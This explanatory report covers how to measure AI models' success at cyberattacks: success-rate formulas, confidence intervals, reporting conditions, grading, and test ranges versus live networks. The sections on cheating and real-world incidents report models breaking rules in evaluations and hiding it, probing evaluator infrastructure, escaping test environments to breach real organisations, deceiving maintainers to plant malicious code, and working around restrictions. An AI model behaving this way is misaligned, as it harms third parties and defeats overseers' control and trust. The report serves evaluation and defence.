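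Keeping a model on the developer's servers also lets the developer watch for misuse. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. It could not have discovered the campaign if the attackers had downloaded an open model.

Restricting access to the strongest models also delays their use by attackers. RAND noted in June that attention had focused on Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected users, while public models could already solve challenges that people using chatbots had failed to solve the year before. If open-weight models catch up with Astra in 2027, as the NCSC expects, AISI's results from tests with safeguards off will become a much better guide to what an ordinary criminal can obtain.

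## How should success rates be measured on realistic and live targets?

A model with a 30% chance of completing an attack will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, but it will rarely succeed three times in a row. Because "success rate" can refer to several quantities, people could fairly use the same results to call the model dangerous or unreliable.

### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

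Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a model makes k independent attempts and p stays the same, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. That gives three rates:

| Rate | Formula | p = 30%, three attempts | p = 30%, ten attempts | p = 90%, ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A given attempt succeeds | p | 30% | 30% | 90% |
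| At least one succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Every attempt succeeds | pᵏ | 2.7% | 0.0006% | 35% |

A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, while a spy who expects a single chance cares about the success rate per attempt. A company that wants a model to run its authorised security tests every week needs it to work every time. Even at a 90% success rate per attempt, the model would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting through ten weeks without a failure.

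The formulas give wrong results when p is an average over targets that differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on one network and never on another, so its average is 30%. With ten attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve the first network and never the second, for a solve rate of about half, while the formula gives 97% for p = 30%. Its chance of three successes in a row would average 10.8%, four times what the formula gives. Applying the formulas to each target separately and then averaging the results avoids both errors.

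Attempts on the same target may not be independent. A model may make the same mistake every time, which makes extra attempts less useful, or an early attempt may change the target for later ones.

Defenders are the most important reason for such a change. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability q of getting the attacker shut out for good. Even with unlimited retries, the attacker's chance of succeeding is then p / (p + q − pq). At p = 30%, that chance is 81% if q is 10% and 46% if q is 50%. If the first failure always leads staff to disconnect the entry machine or fix the flaw, q is 100%. The attacker then has only one attempt, with a 30% chance of success, so the 97% figure would be badly misleading.

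### How much ten attempts can show

Testers can't observe p, so they estimate it from a limited number of runs. An exact 95% interval gives the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the number of successes. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is the value of p at which 3 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is 73.5%, the solution to p¹² = 0.025.

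| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 62–99.8% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |

These intervals are wide enough to change how some well-known results should be interpreted. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares the newer version of Mythos Preview with an earlier one that "had managed just 3 of 10". If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence for it.

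The uncertainty also affects estimates for repeated attempts. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten more is 97%, but the ends of the interval give 50% and nearly 100%. The chance of three successes in a row could be anywhere from 0.03% to 28%.

More runs would help, and on a simulated network they aren't especially expensive. At the median cost of $168 in AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a hundred runs would use about $17,000 of computing. Constantin reports that the test ran from 10 to 13 November. AISI must have done several runs at once, because twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours would not fit into four days one after another. Reading a hundred long transcripts to check what the model did could be the larger obstacle.

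Repeated runs on the same few targets add less information than the same number of runs on new targets. Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios ten times each to estimate the average success rate on scenarios of that kind. Let ρ measure how alike the outcomes on one scenario are, where 0 means no more alike than outcomes on different scenarios and 1 means identical. The 100 runs then give about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9ρ) independent runs. At ρ = 0.5 that is about 18, so adding scenarios would improve the estimate much more than repeating the old ones.

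### What a report should state

Best practice for these tests is still developing. AISI notes that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining it. At a minimum, a report on an attack test should state the eight conditions below, since each can change the success rate. AISI's account of Zero Energy, as Zorz and Thesis9 describe it, covers most of them well:

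| Condition | Zero Energy |
| --- | --- |
| Information supplied | The objective and nothing else |
| Starting position | A machine with network access but no login credentials for the target's domains, plus unintended access from a router error |
| Tools | A standard security-testing system, with no internet access |
| Budget | GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 |
| Safeguards | Off |
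| Defences | Automated endpoint protection, but no human or AI responders |
| Human help | None |
| Excluded runs | One of GPT-6 Astra's 12, because of an infrastructure fault |

The budget row gives what the model used, but a report should also give the limit and say how many failed runs reached it.

A label such as "hardened" can leave out important details about the defences. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines also had only updates from before September 2026, so in the November tests they could still have had flaws that newer updates fixed. The result still has value, but a reader comparing Zero Energy with a real company would want to know about both choices.

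The report should also define success precisely. To succeed on Zero Energy, a model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research domain. Zorz lists this narrow goal among the test's limitations, because an attacker might also want to steal particular files, stay hidden for months or shut the company down.

Testers should pay more attention to excluded runs, because leaving them out can change the results considerably. Excluding GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run raises the lower end of its interval from about 62% to 72%. The effect was larger in the earlier study where outages interrupted 39 of Claude Sonnet's 100 attempts. Its success rate was 61% if those attempts counted as failures and 100% if they were excluded. Testers should decide before the test which faults justify an exclusion, then report the success rate both with and without the excluded runs.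 Otherwise they may look harder for technical reasons to exclude a run when the model fails than when it succeeds.

### Checking that a success is real

Agents often report successes they haven't achieved, so a test should check the outcome without relying on what the agent writes. In Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, the grader creates a fresh random value and tests whether the submitted exploit can retrieve it. The result travels through a separate channel, so an agent can't pass by printing what the grader expects. The agent also sees only which stages it has passed, which limits what it can learn by submitting many guesses.

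An automatic check can still count the wrong thing. ExploitBench gives an agent permanent credit for a stage once any submission passes it, so the score shows that the agent passed the stage at least once, not that it could do so again. A captured flag shows that the agent reached the secret but not how, and Mythos Preview captured some of its flags on ExploitGym by exploiting flaws other than the assigned one. Evaluators still have to check how the agent succeeded, by reading the transcript or adding intermediate checkpoints.

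#### Prohibited shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines how often models try to cheat on its cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model it examined tried this in some attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

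AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the detected rates as lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends on how developers train a model as well as on its ability.

The models' answers and written reasoning were both poor guides to whether they had cheated. When asked, they often failed to acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Many cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

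Attempted cheating doesn't always inflate a score. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised the results. But it says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating can also lower a score if an agent uses up its budget on forbidden methods when it could have solved the task properly.

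Real attackers don't follow rules, so it is reasonable to count some successes that depend on shortcuts. A model that reaches its goal through a neighbouring machine, for example, may be showing exactly the skill a criminal would want. But a model that takes the answer from the grading software has used something that exists only in a test, and one that finds a published solution may fail against an unfamiliar target. A tester could report two rates, one for successes within the rules and one that adds shortcuts available to a real attacker. Both would exclude answers taken from the test itself.

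#### Unsolvable tasks and leaked answers

A configuration error made the task in one of AISI's cyber tests impossible. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leaked information, but said the attempt could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

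Unsolvable tasks also lower the success rate. If 20 of 100 tasks have no solution, a model that solves 40 scores 40%, even though it solved half of the solvable tasks. Testers can avoid this by having a person or a known program complete each task first. They can't do that for tests like FrontierCyber, where models look for flaws nobody has found yet, so a score there shows how much a model achieved but not how close it came to the maximum.

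It can also be useful to include cases where no attack will work. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 cases from 35 real projects, each using a component with a known flaw, and asked whether the flaw actually affected the project. Experts judged that it did in only 29.3% of the cases, so an agent that always answered "not affected" would be right 70.7% of the time. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, was right 71.1% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more. It wasn't merely guessing, since it identified 54.6% of the affected cases, but overall accuracy doesn't show this. Its accuracy also varied between its three runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

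To keep the answers from the agents, Shi and colleagues stored the labels outside the agents' environment and removed the projects' version history, which could have revealed later fixes. The agents could search the web, but no public page contained the labels because the experts had written them themselves.

That approach doesn't work as well for exploitation tests built on public flaws, because other people may have published working exploits. OpenAI dealt with this by building its newer version of ExploitBench from recent flaws, but testers have to keep replacing these as they age. Cutting off the internet also prevents agents from looking up answers, but it makes the test somewhat less realistic.

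### When tests reached real systems

Until mid-2026, evaluators commonly gave agents internet access to make tests more realistic. Incidents that summer made this much harder to justify. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means.

#### Hugging Face and Anthropic's audit

One of the incidents involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI GPT-5.6 model escaped its test environment and that an attack on Hugging Face's systems followed. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* says the agents had been trying to solve a challenge. So the intrusion was a side effect of the test, and nobody had told the agents to attack the company.

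The case led Anthropic to audit 141,006 of its own evaluations, and it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' networks. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the immediate cause was a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the same partner had built the evaluations behind all four cases Anthropic eventually identified.

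The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic put only part of the blame on whoever connected the test to the internet, although the models were arguably doing what the test asked. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming a "failure of operational security" and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

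Irregular had a similar problem on 29 July, during a capture-the-flag evaluation of OpenAI's models. According to CyberScoop, a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, and they exploited a real site that they mistook for part of the test. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents in the same testing environment that involved other labs. A mistake by one outside tester can therefore affect several developers.

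#### AISI's July incident

AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs in an evaluation that compared an existing range with a new one. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

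Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol run took the other two. Since the actions came from 10 runs, Mythos 5 must have taken such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for Sol.

The runs behind these rates can't be treated as independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and CyberScoop reports that Sol reused credentials another agent had left behind. A tester can delete everything between runs in a closed range, but on the open internet an agent can change the conditions for the next run without the tester noticing, which makes both task success and misbehaviour difficult to measure.

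AISI identified several causes. The agents were persistent, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. That doesn't fully explain the problem, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone. Its monitoring was also too general. A security alert about unusual traffic revealed the problem after the fact, but staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

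It is still unclear whether the agents knew they were affecting real people. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and plans to have METR review it independently. Either way, future tests need a boundary that works both when a model mistakes reality for a simulation and when it knowingly breaks the rules.

#### Tighter controls and their effect on measurement

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which used to be the default for these ranges. It is adding controls on which outside services an agent can reach, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI said it would review how outside testers request internet access and when a test should stop.

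Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. The system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found that models had taken advantage of several configuration errors, though none of these led to a compromise outside the test.

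In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had targeted government websites, among other things, and that the company planned better monitoring and more frequent reports on the models' behaviour. In its own account, Anthropic called the impact minimal, but wrote that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of these actions occurred during ordinary internal use, so cutting off internet access for evaluations can't remove all the risk.

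These restrictions may lower success rates, because an agent cannot look up an advisory or download a missing program. The drop may be small for the strongest models, since both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline. For weaker models, a tester could load approved documentation and software into the range beforehand and list them in the report.

A run can also go unfinished because a monitor automatically stops the attack when the agent tries to leave the range. It is better to report these runs as a separate category, because counting them as ordinary failures would understate the agent's technical skill and excluding them would hide the attempt to leave. Otherwise, a developer's model could appear weaker or better behaved simply because its monitor is stricter.

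### Closed replicas, staging copies and live networks

After these incidents, the most realistic target isn't automatically the best one. Testers can choose between a closed replica such as an AISI range, a staging copy that an organisation keeps for trying out changes, and a working network whose owner has authorised an attack:

| | Closed replica | Staging copy | Authorised live test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
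| Realism | Limited to what the designers include | Much of the real software and configuration, usually without real users | Real users, data, staff and accidents |
| Repeatability | High, because testers can reset it | Fairly high if testers preserve a fixed version | Low, because the network and its defenders change |
| Consent | Simple, since the tester controls everything | Owner's permission, and possibly that of suppliers | Owner's permission, which may not cover partners or customers |
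| Containment | Strong if nothing connects to the outside | Depends on separation from the live system | Weak, since mistakes have real effects |

#### Replicas for measuring rates

A closed replica is the best place to measure a success rate because the tester can give every model the same starting conditions, run it many times and undo the effects of each attempt. Software updates can still change how a flaw behaves or prevent someone from rebuilding the test months later, so Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every program their targets depend on.

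Replicas can be fairly realistic. Ghanem describes AISI's plan to include different operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software. But designers can include only what they think of, and few would think to add an access point left over from an old programme for reporting vulnerabilities. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a human red team that used one to get into a critical infrastructure organisation after its phishing emails had failed.

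#### Staging copies for real mistakes

A staging copy can preserve mistakes of this kind without exposing real data. AISI searched a staging copy of its own research platform and found a weakness that the live version shared. Testers could use the same approach to measure a proper success rate if they saved one version of the copy and restored it before each run.

The main danger of testing on a staging copy is an overlooked connection to the live system, such as a shared password or a service that both versions use. An agent that finds and uses one has left the test, perhaps without detecting it. Anthropic's experience suggests that telling the agent it is in a simulation gives no protection if that is false. A staging copy also has no employees at work, so it is a poor test of whether anyone would notice an attack.

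#### Live tests for detection and response

Only a live test shows how the staff, alerts and network behave together on an ordinary day. But it gives little evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because defenders learn from the first attempt and the owner may not permit another. One success in one attempt gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. Testing many organisations once each would be more informative. If a model got into 6 of 20, the interval would be 12% to 54%, and the rate would be useful to a regulator if the 20 were a fair sample.

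The owner's consent may not cover everything an attack reaches. In another assessment, CISA found that the target had trust relationships with several partner organisations, and CISA's team was able to move into one of them. A tester needs either the partner's agreement or a boundary that stops the attack before it reaches the partner. This matters even more with AI agents, given that in Yu, Zhang and colleagues' study, 15 of 20 professionals using one went outside the permitted scope.

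Cleaning up after a live test can also be hard. The organisation in CISA's assessment didn't notice the team during the first phase, and it understood the full extent of the compromise only after examining records from all its systems. An AI agent can take thousands of actions in a day, so a live test should start only once complete, independent logging is in place.

Human red teams handle some of these risks by having contacts inside the organisation who know about the exercise. When CISA's team used the leftover access point, it immediately told those contacts. The university that hosted the ARTEMIS test also had its IT staff approve suspicious actions, which made the test safer but less realistic. Testers should report who knew about the test and how often they intervened.

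#### Separating the break-in from what follows

AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from outside the network and, separately, from a foothold inside it. The chance of a complete attack is the chance of breaking in multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal once inside. A model that breaks in 20% of the time and then reaches the goal in 90% of those cases would complete 18% of attacks from outside. Testing only from a foothold would give a success rate of 90%, and testing only from outside would give 18% without showing that the break-in was the main obstacle.

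Multiplying the two results gives the end-to-end rate only if the supplied foothold resembles one the model would gain on its own. A real break-in might give the model fewer permissions, use up most of its budget or alert the defenders, any of which would make the rest of the attack harder. AISI would therefore still need complete runs from outside to measure the end-to-end rate, and the inside tests would help explain it.
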